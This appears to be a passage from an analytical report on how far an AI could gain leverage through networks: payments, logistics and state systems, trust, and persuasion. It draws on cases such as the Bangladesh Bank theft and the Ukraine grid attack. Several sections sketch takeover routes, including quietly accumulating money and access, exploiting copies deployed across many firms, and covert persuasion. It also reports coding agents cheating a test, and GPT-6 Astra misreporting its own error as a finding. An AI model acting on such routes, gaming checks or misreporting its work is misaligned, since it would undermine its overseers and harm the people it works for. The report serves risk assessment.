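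METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. In a separate METR survey (2026), respondents typically estimated that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the first trial's developers had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group.

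The slowdown of early 2025 had therefore probably disappeared within a year. The follow-up can't show whether the tools had improved at picking up a project's unwritten knowledge or developers had learned to give them work that didn't need it.

### Rebuilding games without the source code

Companies sell most video games as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. They keep the source code, the readable version that programmers write. Decompiling a game means recreating source code from its machine code. Hobbyists do this to move old games to new machines, modify them or look for glitches. Decompiling even a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years.

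On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a website where these volunteers shared tools and tracked their progress, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator, known as Encounter, who wrote that models such as GPT-6 Astra could greatly speed up decompilation given "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". Outsiders had begun to copy unfinished projects and have AI complete them.

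According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, volunteers had already worked for five or six years on many of the games in the headlines, and AI mostly completed the last stretch, where such projects used to stall. But agents also sped up projects that were far from finished. Willison describes a project to decompile Snowboard Kids 2, in which the share of matching code rose from 20% to 25% between early September and mid-November 2025. The programmer then had a coding agent work through the remaining functions (small units of a program) by itself, starting with the simplest, and the share reached 45% in about two weeks.

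In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, the programmer Maurice Heumann (2026) describes how his team set AI agents to rebuild a popular shooting game, at first without a way to check the results. Three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, and the rebuilt version started up, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but, in Heumann's words, "semantically wrong". The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. When an agent wrote a comment to justify a change, the reviewer tended to accept the excuse without comparing the code with the original.

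Heumann concluded that the team had never defined what counted as correct and needed an automatic pass-or-fail test for each function. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, which identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the new test. After three months, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The models and the agents' instructions also changed during those months, so the improvement can't be attributed to the test alone. But the first month shows that agents can produce a convincing imitation of an undocumented program while getting much of it wrong.

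### Why an automatic check helps so much

In a "matching" decompilation, the programmer runs the new source code through the original compiler, with the original settings, and compares the result with the game as sold. If every byte is the same, the two programs must behave identically on the same machine, whatever a player does. Nobody has to understand why the code is written as it is to make this comparison. It also takes very little computing time, so an agent can repeat it for hours.

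Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 5% chance of getting a difficult function right on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. But the agent needs a way to check its attempts to know which to keep.

Real attempts are less independent than this. Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out how programs behave without their source code. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the problems on one attempt and 68.7% within four. Four independent attempts at the same success rate would have solved about 96%, so the model must have kept failing on the same problems. Repeated attempts helped, but not as much as switching to GPT-6 Astra, which solved 88.0% on one attempt and 99.2% within four.

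TechSpot points out that the same method works wherever someone can compare old and new outputs, including for the batch jobs banks use to process many transactions together. Comparing outputs is a weaker test than matching bytes, because it covers only the cases somebody tries. If a new payroll program reproduces 10,000 randomly chosen old payslips without an error, one can be about 95% confident that it would get fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar payslips wrong. But if all the payslips came from the summer, the test would miss the night workers' extra day in March.

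Even a perfect match recovers only what a program does. The rebuilt payroll program would keep paying the extra day, and nobody would know whether the agreement behind it had expired. Matching code may also be bad code. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, a hobbyist's account of the work, recommends code that a programmer of the time would plausibly have written, because later functions can then share its parts. Someone has to judge whether the code is plausible in this sense, because comparing bytes can't test for it.

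Naur was therefore right that the reasons behind a program can be lost, but "strictly impossible" now looks too strong a description of recovering the rest of its theory. Naur counted adapting a program to new demands as part of having its theory, and hobbyists adapt rebuilt games to run on machines their original developers never planned for. Their success is uneven, since Encounter also complained of barely functional versions that people rushed out with AI.

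### Results on whole jobs

Most office work has no original to compare an AI's output with. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

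AI is therefore also improving quickly at work that only people can judge. But freelancers are outsiders too, so clients have to put most of what freelancers need into the brief and the attached files. Although the index tests professional skill well, it is a poor test of whether an AI can work without an insider's knowledge.

The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing that when it tried models on its own work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that the group applies to its employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made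 a simple one. The examples evidently weren't enough for the model to identify which features of the house style mattered.

Other failures had little to do with Epoch's habits. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the models' maximum output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher from any organisation should have caught this mistake.

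When Hong reported on newer models in November, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, still short of the standard for employees, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with this bias can't make up for a missing check by grading its own work. Heumann's reviewing agent had a similar problem when it accepted its colleagues' excuses. Epoch had already handed basic charts over to AI, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

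OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers a company whose agents have far better access to internal code and records than an outsider. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users.

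The first figure is easy to explain, because a training run produces a steady stream of measurements. The second fits less well with the idea that agents do well wherever software can check the result, since engineers can test serving code for speed and correctness. The code may have to work with other systems in ways the tests don't cover, or the tasks may be harder. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI said its agents handled well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

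### Finding out what a system does and what people want from it

Missing documentation therefore matters little when an agent is a capable programmer and can easily test what a system does, but it matters much more when only a colleague can explain what somebody wanted. An agent cannot learn by running tests whether the company still owes its night workers the extra day. It has to ask someone who remembers the strike, or find the agreement in a drawer or an old email.

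An actor seeking strategic leverage has its own aims, so it may not need to know why a company's payroll program was written as it was. To divert the company's payments, it only has to predict what the program will do. The reasons behind the program matter if the actor wants to keep the company running afterwards, because a change made without knowing them could lose night workers a day's pay. The workers would complain, and someone would look into the program.

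Testing a program freely also depends on having a copy of it. The hobbyists could run a game on their own machines and fail as often as they liked without anyone noticing. A bank's payment system runs on the bank's computers, where failed attempts may leave log entries that security staff read. An intruder who copied the program could study it in private, but would still have to guess at the data and the other systems it connects to. An agent working for the bank would have a much easier time, since the bank would probably give it a test version and a colleague who could answer its questions.

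## How much financial, logistical and state power runs through networks

Getting power through a network requires access, authority and enforcement. Access is the ability to enter an instruction that the system will carry out. Authority is the right, recognised by other people, to give that instruction. Enforcement is whatever settles the matter when someone objects, such as a court order, a police officer or an engineer who pulls out a cable. A thief with a stolen password has access without authority, and an owner who forgets the password keeps the right to give instructions but can't enter them. Figures on how digital the world has become mostly measure access, so they can make power seem easier to get through networks than it is.

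### Money and payments

Nearly all money is a record on a computer. According to the Bank of England's *How is money created?*, notes and coins made up 3% of the money in the UK in 2019. Deposits at ordinary banks made up 79%, and the other 18% was reserves, which banks hold at the central bank. When a bank lends someone £100, it creates the money by adding £100 to the borrower's account.

Payments are a little less digital. US consumers made an average of 47 payments a month in 2025, 14% of them in cash (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026, *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*). Five out of six cash payments were for less than $25, so cash almost certainly has a smaller share by value. But only 37% of all payments were remote, and an agent with an account could make those by itself. Consumers made the other 63% in person, at places such as grocery shops and petrol stations, though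 most of these payments then ran over a card network.

An agent can spend electronic money from anywhere, but a bank can just as easily freeze the account remotely, and a court or government can order it to. A customer can dispute a card payment, and the card company may then take the money back from the shop. Large transfers between banks are harder to undo. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), a lawsuit over money stolen from its account in New York, notes that transfers through Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large payments, are often final when sent. The sender must then persuade the receiving bank to return the money, or go to court.

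Banks in most countries have to check who a customer is before they open an account. After that, their software mostly checks whether an instruction comes with the right credentials. Anyone can create a bitcoin address without showing ID, and no bank can reverse a bitcoin transfer. But most large exchanges that turn bitcoin into ordinary money check identity, and the companies that issue some digital dollars can freeze them. An AI could avoid identity checks by using a human partner's account, but the partner or the bank could cut off its access.

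### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On 4 February 2016 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York received 35 payment instructions, totalling $951 million, that an unauthorised user had sent in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, according to PCIJ's *What went before the Bangladesh Bank heist* (2020). The New York bank carried out five, worth about $101 million. A bank in Sri Lanka became suspicious of one transfer and returned the $20 million. The thieves kept about $81 million, or 8.5% of what they had tried to take.

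The thieves also needed people and places in Manila. In May 2015, nine months before the theft, someone opened four dollar accounts at one branch of RCBC, a large Philippine bank, and left them unused. Bangladesh Bank says the account holders were fictitious, which would mean the identity check had failed before any money moved. The money went from the branch to casinos, where it disappeared.

Bangladesh Bank alleges that the theft worked only because a network of bankers, businesses and casinos cooperated. The bank had a reason to say this because it was suing them. But a Philippine court convicted the branch manager on eight counts of money laundering in 2019 and sentenced her to between 32 and 56 years in prison, according to *WHAT WENT BEFORE*, a Philippine news summary of the case. A senior Bangladeshi investigator also suspected some of the central bank's own technicians of helping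 the thieves.

The authorities had more success punishing people and companies within their reach than getting the money back. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC a record one billion pesos. CPO Magazine put the amount recovered at only about $15 million, which came from a man who arranged visits by rich gamblers. The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025) reports that a Bangladeshi court ordered the confiscation of the full loss from RCBC. The court has no police in Manila, so it needs Philippine authorities' help to enforce the order. The criminal case in Bangladesh has hardly moved. In November 2026, the Bangladeshi news outlet bdnews24 reported the hundredth postponement of the investigators' report.

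The thieves kept most of the $81 million because they got it out of the banking system. The other $20 million was still in the system, so a single suspicious bank could send it back. According to the complaint, North Korean hackers carried out the break-in. If that is correct, the people who gave the orders also had a state to protect them. An AI seeking starting capital would find $81 million very useful, but the theft gave the thieves no lasting control over the central bank, which still manages Bangladesh's reserves.

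### Work that people can do from home

The share of jobs that people can do from home is a rough measure of how much of an economy an online actor could take part in. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified every US occupation by whether people could do it entirely at home. They found that 37% of jobs qualified, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. A job that people can do at home therefore pays about 45% more on average than one they can't, since

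(46 / 37) / (54 / 63) ≈ 1.45.

In 85 other countries, the two economists found that the share was lower where incomes were lower.

According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, the researchers saw 37% as an upper limit, and just over 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic. The estimate also concerns what people can do remotely. AI agents are improving quickly, but they still fail at many remote tasks, as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index showed.

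Remote jobs also depend on work done in particular places. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, Dingel and Neiman note that jobs people can do at home probably depend on jobs they can't. A purchasing manager can work from home only while somebody else unloads the lorries. If the warehouse staff walked out, she could achieve less than her wages suggest.

A remote worker gets access from a login the employer issues and authority from the job. That authority may be limited. For example, a payroll clerk can prepare the month's payments but often needs a manager to approve them. In a dispute, the employer can cancel the login within minutes. A human clerk could then sue for unpaid wages, but an AI agent would need a person or company to bring the case.

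### Ordering goods and moving them

Logistics has no comparable percentage, but it is fairly clear which parts software can handle. A program can compare suppliers, place an order, book space on a ship, plan a lorry's route and file a customs declaration. People still load and drive most vehicles, and a customs officer may open the container. Somebody also has to unlock the door at the destination, which the Stockholm café's agent did not account for when it scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday.

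Some of the authority in this chain is moving onto networks too. Cargo owners have traditionally relied on a paper bill of lading, which the carrier issues and the holder presents to collect the goods. A 2023 British law gives electronic versions the same legal force. An actor with the right accounts could therefore buy and sell a cargo while it is at sea without anyone handling paper. For some goods, such as weapons and certain advanced chips, the actor would also need a government export licence.

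In a dispute, physical possession matters most. An owner can redirect a container with a message, but a port can hold it until a court decides who is right. An unpaid seller can keep the goods in the warehouse. A buyer that exists only online can't fetch them itself, and anyone it sends has to get past the gate.

Interrupting a supply chain from a distance is much easier than directing one. The BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told* reports that a cyber attack stalled production at several Jaguar Land Rover factories in September 2025. To have the same factories deliver cars to an address of their choice, the attackers would have needed help from drivers and dispatchers who had no reason to give it, and the cars would have been easy to find.

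### What a state does by computer

A percentage for how much government power runs through networks would mean little, because the same decision often starts in a database and ends with an official visiting someone's home. Modern governments use computers to collect tax returns, pay benefits, register land and companies, and check passports. Computers can handle nearly the whole process of paying benefits. If the record shows that a person qualifies, the payment goes out, and if the system fails, as New Jersey's did in 2020, people may not get money they are owed.

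Other functions depend on people obeying orders, which networks can carry but can't enforce. Police arrest suspects, guards keep prisoners in their cells, and soldiers hold territory.

Suppose an intruder alters a land register to list himself as the owner of a family's house. He needs only access to change the entry. He has no authority to do so, but a buyer who trusted the register might still pay him before finding out. To evict the family, he would need a court and bailiffs, and the family would tell the court what had happened. The government could then restore the old entry from a backup or paper deeds, if it had kept them.

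States also provide much of the enforcement in finance and trade. A court official uses a computer to send an order freezing an account, but the bank obeys because a court or regulator can punish it if it refuses. An intruder who forged such an order might succeed for a day, until the account holder complained and the bank telephoned the court.

An AI agent that a government had lawfully appointed to an official's post would be in a much stronger position than an intruder, because staff would normally obey it. The government could still remove the agent, but this would be harder if the agent had replaced the people who knew how to do the work.

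### A power cut that staff ended by hand

On 23 December 2015 intruders took remote control of equipment at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training firm SANS and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, describes these as the first publicly acknowledged cyber attacks to cause power cuts. The intruders had begun studying the companies' systems about six months earlier, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*.

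The intruders also wrecked some of the digital controls that operators needed to restore power remotely. But many substations still had manual controls from the Soviet period, so crews with local knowledge could work without the computers. They drove out, found the circuit breakers that the intruders had opened, and restored power by hand within six hours, E&E News reported in 2016. Suzanne Spaulding, a US official, credited "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go".

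The companies took much longer to recover fully and were still running their networks under constraints in late February 2016. Even so, SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* suggests that the intruders were most likely testing what they could do, in which case an outage of a few hours may have been enough for them.

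The intruders could operate the equipment without any authority because they had access to the same controls as the staff. But they couldn't enforce their control once the companies objected because, unlike an attacker with soldiers nearby, they couldn't stop a crew from reaching a substation.

### Whether manual fallbacks are disappearing

Gaining access to networks is getting easier for AI. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Defenders of the sufficiency view can also argue that Ukraine was lucky to have Soviet switches, and that richer countries are getting rid of similar ones.

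The power industry provides some evidence for this. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents US utilities, told E&E News in 2016 that the industry had rushed into automation over the previous 15 years, almost blind to the security risks. Marty Edwards, then a US government specialist in industrial control systems, pointed out that running a grid by hand is harder when the staff are scattered across several states. Three other experts recalled a worker they called Fred, who slept at his substation and changed settings when told to. They wanted the industry to hire some workers like him again, or to give the most important equipment backup controls with no outside connection.

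Lawmakers and utilities have tried to preserve these skills. Senator Jim Risch's office (2016) announced a bill to study replacing some networked controls with ones that people operate. Kauffman, in *The ‘MacGyver Project’*, describes a later effort by utilities to preserve mechanical switches and the ability to run the grid without its digital systems. Aaronson said the country must "make sure we don't lose" this ability, which implies that it could be lost. These are experts' judgements, not a count of the substations that crews can still operate by hand. Some specialists think the effort is a mistake, and Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called it "a step backward" if it came at the expense of better digital defences.

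Cash fell from about a third of US consumer payments in 2016 to 14% in 2025. People aged 18 to 24 used it for two payments a month, three fewer than the year before, while people over 55 used it for ten. If young people keep these habits, cash use will keep falling. But total cash use has been fairly stable in recent years, and more than 90% of consumers have no plans to give it up. About 70% of in-person cash payments came from people who prefer another method, so many Americans still treat cash as a backup. The average person carries $69, enough to buy food for a few days but not to pay rent.

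Companies may be the least prepared. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, according to *Senior Execs Falling Short on Cyber-Attack Preparedness, NCSC Warns* in Infosecurity Magazine. The centre's head told business leaders that they must know how to keep going without their IT systems. The government also advised firms to keep their emergency plans on paper, which suggests that most did not already do so. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the AI Security Institute's results, the centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

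The reply is therefore partly right. Fallbacks are weakening in payments and probably in many companies. People can lose the knowledge behind them without noticing, because nobody needs it on an ordinary day. Rebuilding it means training staff and keeping equipment that looks redundant. As companies give more routine work to AI agents, fewer employees will have done that work themselves.

An intruder gains bargaining power, but not command, when the victim loses its fallback. If Ukraine's crews had been unable to close the breakers by hand, the intruders still couldn't have made the companies' staff obey them. They could have offered to end the blackout in return for something, and the offer would have become more tempting every day. Disruption gives an attacker strategic leverage when the victim can't repair the damage quickly and believes the attacker will keep a bargain.

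### How long online leverage lasts

An actor that works only through networks can gain several kinds of leverage, but some last much longer than others once someone contests them. Money in a bank account is among the easiest to get and to lose. A bank can freeze it the same day, although the actor keeps whatever it has already bought, such as goods in a friendly warehouse or the loyalty of people it has paid.

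Disruption lasts until the victim finds a way around it. In Ukraine that took hours, and at a company without a manual alternative it could take weeks. Repeated attacks could prolong the disruption, but each one gives defenders a reason to disconnect the systems under attack.

Copied information can last longest, because nobody can take back every copy. The Bangladesh Bank complaint alleges that the same North Korean hackers stole confidential files from Sony Pictures in 2014 and demanded money. A company can change its passwords after such a theft, but a rival or blackmailer will still know its secrets. The leverage fades as the secrets go out of date, and ends if the victim publishes them first.

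Control over what officials, police or workers do lasts only while they cooperate. A forged order may work until somebody calls to check. Delegated authority can last for years if the owner is satisfied, but the owner can usually revoke it unless the agent has become too hard to replace.

Attackers benefit most from the time they have before anyone objects. The intruders who cut power in Ukraine had about six months to prepare, and the outage lasted about six hours. The accounts in Manila sat unused for nine months before the theft. An AI could likewise build up money, information and access over a long quiet period, and would be strongest if it could achieve its aim before its opponents reacted. To keep its position after that, it would need people who sided with it because they trusted it or because it paid them.

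## Trust, reputation and personal ties as sources of power

A stolen password lets an intruder give a computer instructions, but it doesn't make anyone willing to help when somebody challenges those instructions. People help those they know, trust or owe a favour. Social capital is the resources that a person or group can draw on through these relationships.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu located social capital in relationships of "mutual acquaintance and recognition". According to Social Capital Research's *Bourdieu on social capital*, he thought only people who worked to gain position and goodwill acquired it. The American sociologist James Coleman stressed closed networks. If a trader's partners all know one another, they can punish him together for breaking a promise, so each of them can take the risk of relying on him. Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances often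 help people more than close friends do, because acquaintances move in other circles and hear different news.

Social capital is different from information, though people get information through it. An AI agent could work out who a minister's friends are from photographs, guest lists and company records. It would then know whom the minister would ring for a favour, but those friends would have no reason to do the favour for the agent. They help the minister because of what he has done for them and may do again. A list of the friends would still be useful to someone who wanted to bribe one of them or impersonate the minister.

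### How much ties are worth

Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital I*, used data on 21 billion Facebook friendships to compare American counties. They ranked people by economic position, using measures such as education and neighbourhood income. People in the lower half had 38.8% of their friends in the upper half, compared with 70.6% for people in the upper half.

Poor children later earned more in counties where poorer people had more friends from the better-off half of the population, with a correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match). In Minneapolis, 49% of poorer people's friends were in that half, and children from low-income families reached the 43rd percentile of household income on average by age 35. In Indianapolis, the figures were 32% and the 34th percentile. Chetty and colleagues estimate that if poorer children grew up in counties with as many cross-class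 friendships as the average richer child's county, their adult incomes would be 20% higher. Counties with many such friendships may also have better schools or employers, so the correlation doesn't prove that the friendships caused the difference.

Volunteering and tight-knit networks of the kind Coleman described were both only weakly related to poor children's later incomes. Knowing people with resources seems to matter more than belonging to a close community, at least for getting richer. An AI with a few contacts in a finance ministry might therefore have more social capital than one with a million devoted users.

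Experiments on the professional networking site LinkedIn give better evidence of cause and effect. In 2015 and 2019 the company randomly varied the new contacts it recommended to more than 20 million members, so that some formed more weak ties and others more strong ones. Researchers then looked for members who, at least a year after connecting with someone, took a job at a firm where that contact already worked. Moderately weak ties helped most. The chance of such a move rose with the number of contacts the two people shared, up to about ten, and then fell. New contacts who rarely exchanged messages with the member were also more useful than those who often did.

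These ties began with a click on a website, which counts against the claim that useful ties need physical presence. However, the members had careers that an employer could check, and many had probably met some of their contacts in person. The experiments therefore don't show that a newcomer without a past can form a useful tie. An AI could invent a past, but it would lose the tie, and perhaps much else, if anyone checked.

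### What AI can persuade people to think and do

An AI without ties might try to win people over by talking to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. A conversation of about nine minutes moved their agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in the average condition. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points.

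Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims, though their claims also tended to be less accurate then. Giving a model information about the person, such as their politics and reasons for their view, added less than half a point on average. An AI therefore seems to need very little local knowledge to change a stranger's mind about a policy.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

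The models' advantage came from how much they wrote. They produced about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. This suggests AI would have less of an advantage in a spoken negotiation, where it couldn't deliver so many words so quickly.

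The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, the researchers went back to people after five to ten months, and AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI could repeat the conversation. Suppose each monthly talk moved someone by 10 points and 40% of the shift survived until the next one. The shift just after a talk would then level off at

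10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

Nobody has yet shown that repeated conversations add up in this way.

AI can also get people to act, at least when the act is small. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mostly among people who already agreed with the cause. In the contest with the canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7, though neither affected a new donation about four and a half months later.

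All these people were paid study participants who had agreed to talk. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly told it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

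Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while one open argument with a chatbot moved opinions in a comparison group by 0.36. The researchers estimated that the two effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote, though chance could explain the smaller one.

Many users in the covert group never heard the argument. The secret instruction raised the share who heard it by 51 percentage points, so the effect on users who heard it because of the instruction was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07. That is still a fifth of the effect of an open argument, presumably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Users of the covert version also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

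### Why agreement is not trust

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has now outperformed trained people at persuasion in experiments, but none of these experiments asked anyone to risk much. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the most anyone could give away was a study bonus of a few pounds. Someone who hands over savings, reveals a secret or obeys an order may lose a great deal if the trust is misplaced. An official who approves an improper payment risks prison, and usually has colleagues who would ask why he did it.

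The persuaders and their audiences were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of experts that AI may not have the same advantage over people whom the audience already knows and trusts. A minister who receives a brilliant argument from an unknown correspondent will probably still ask his adviser about it. But an actor seeking leverage doesn't have to persuade the average official. It could approach thousands and need only a few to agree, provided the rest don't report it.

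In the everyday chatbot experiment, users' trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before the covert persuasion began. That is a small gain, and the researchers were paying people to use the chatbot. The covert persuasion didn't noticeably reduce trust, even though users found the chatbot more biased.

People may also trust an adviser for poor reasons. In the contest with human experts, the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether listeners felt it had lied. An AI adviser could therefore mislead someone for a long time without losing their trust, unless they acted on the advice and saw it fail.

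Some people become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. The company restored the model for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. So users' attachment changed a large company's decision for about six months. People also tell AI companions things they tell nobody else, which gives whoever controls the companion material for influence or blackmail. But most of these users have no authority over anything an ambitious actor would want, and people who love a chatbot won't necessarily let it run their department.

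### Authority that an AI borrows

An AI doesn't need people to like it if it works for an organisation. When a bank's agent tells a customer that a payment has gone through, the customer relies on the bank's reputation and may never think about the software. A letter that an AI writes for a tax office has the same force as one written by a human clerk. Luna, the agent running Andon Labs' San Francisco store, could spend its owner's money from the first day. A stranger could hardly have got that money from a bank through one good conversation.

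Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared models to powerful insiders in October 2026. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes, and that attackers can take control of it. Companies already manage this risk among staff by establishing who people are, limiting what they may do and recording their actions. Nadella wants the same for models, with controls outside the model and a way for an authorised person to stop it mid-task. He also argued that companies should keep authority over the models they use, whoever supplies them.

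The comparison supports parts of both main positions. It implies that a model can already hold a position inside a company from which it could do serious harm, without having spent years earning it. It also implies that the company gives the model its authority and can take it back. Microsoft's advice is sensible, although it also suits Microsoft's business of selling software for managing other companies' models.

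Many companies don't seem to separate what an AI can do from what it may do. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, observes that a bank doesn't let an analyst sign for its treasury account just because she is brilliant. Someone else decides who may sign, and an auditor checks the list. In his view, most companies that adopt AI settle both questions "with a single click" and keep no such list. This is a practitioner's impression, as Neely advises companies and gives no figures. Companies also share secrets with AI suppliers. Nolan (2026) reported in July that several executives and investors were worried about how much of their customers' most sensitive data the AI laboratories could reach.

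A human insider works for one employer, while thousands of organisations may use the same model. If that model had a hidden aim, or an attacker found a way to steer it, it could misuse a little authority in all of them at once. Each organisation could stop its own copy, but none would see the whole pattern. This would amount to leverage only if the copies could do enough before the first organisation noticed and warned the rest.

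### Property, contracts and public office

The law mostly treats an AI as a tool of whoever uses it. Unlike a company, an AI system generally is not a legal person and cannot own a building or go to court. Money an agent earns belongs to the person or company running it, and banks' identity checks would make it hard for the agent to keep its own account.

An AI can still make contracts for others. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all US states have adopted, software can form a contract that binds the people or companies it acts for, even if no person reviews it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for a wrong answer it gave about a refund. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. Rulings like this give the AI no rights, but they make its statements more valuable to customers,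 who know that a company is responsible for them.

An AI could get around much of this by controlling a company. A human partner could register the company, sign as its director and do whatever the AI advised. The company would own the property and sign the contracts. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may allow a company with no human members, run by software under its founding agreement, though other lawyers dispute this. If the company has a human director, the AI depends on that person, who has the legal power to stop following its advice and keep the money.

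An AI system can hold a government title while an elected politician keeps the authority. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would handle government purchasing, but the formal decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it.

### How quickly an AI can get standing

An organisation can give an AI authority as quickly as it can issue a login, provided it trusts the AI enough. That trust can come from trust in the supplier rather than in the particular model. A company that has been happy with a supplier's last three models may switch to a fourth on the day of its release and leave all the permissions unchanged. A new employee doesn't inherit her predecessor's reputation like this. An AI that a well-known developer sells and an established organisation uses can therefore gain standing without spending years earning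 it.

An AI acting on its own could build a record as a reliable seller or consultant under a company's name, but customers would have to see it deliver many times. Personal ties probably take longer still, because a favour creates an obligation only if both sides expect to deal with each other again. Paying people is quicker, although someone who helps only for money may accept a better offer.

Delegated standing is also least useful in a dispute with the person who delegated it. If an AI working for a ministry turned against the minister and he withdrew its authority, it would need people who preferred it to him and could help it. The users who wanted GPT-4o back took a model's side against its owner, but they could only complain or cancel their subscriptions.

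## People who gained money or influence only online

An AI acting on its own behalf would have to get money and followers from people who had never met it. Some humans have done this under false names, and their careers give an idea of how much money and influence an actor can gain when nobody knows who or where it is.

### Satoshi Nakamoto's unspent bitcoins

Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design for Bitcoin in 2008, released the software in January 2009 and stopped communicating in 2011. Nobody has established who this was, or whether it was one person.

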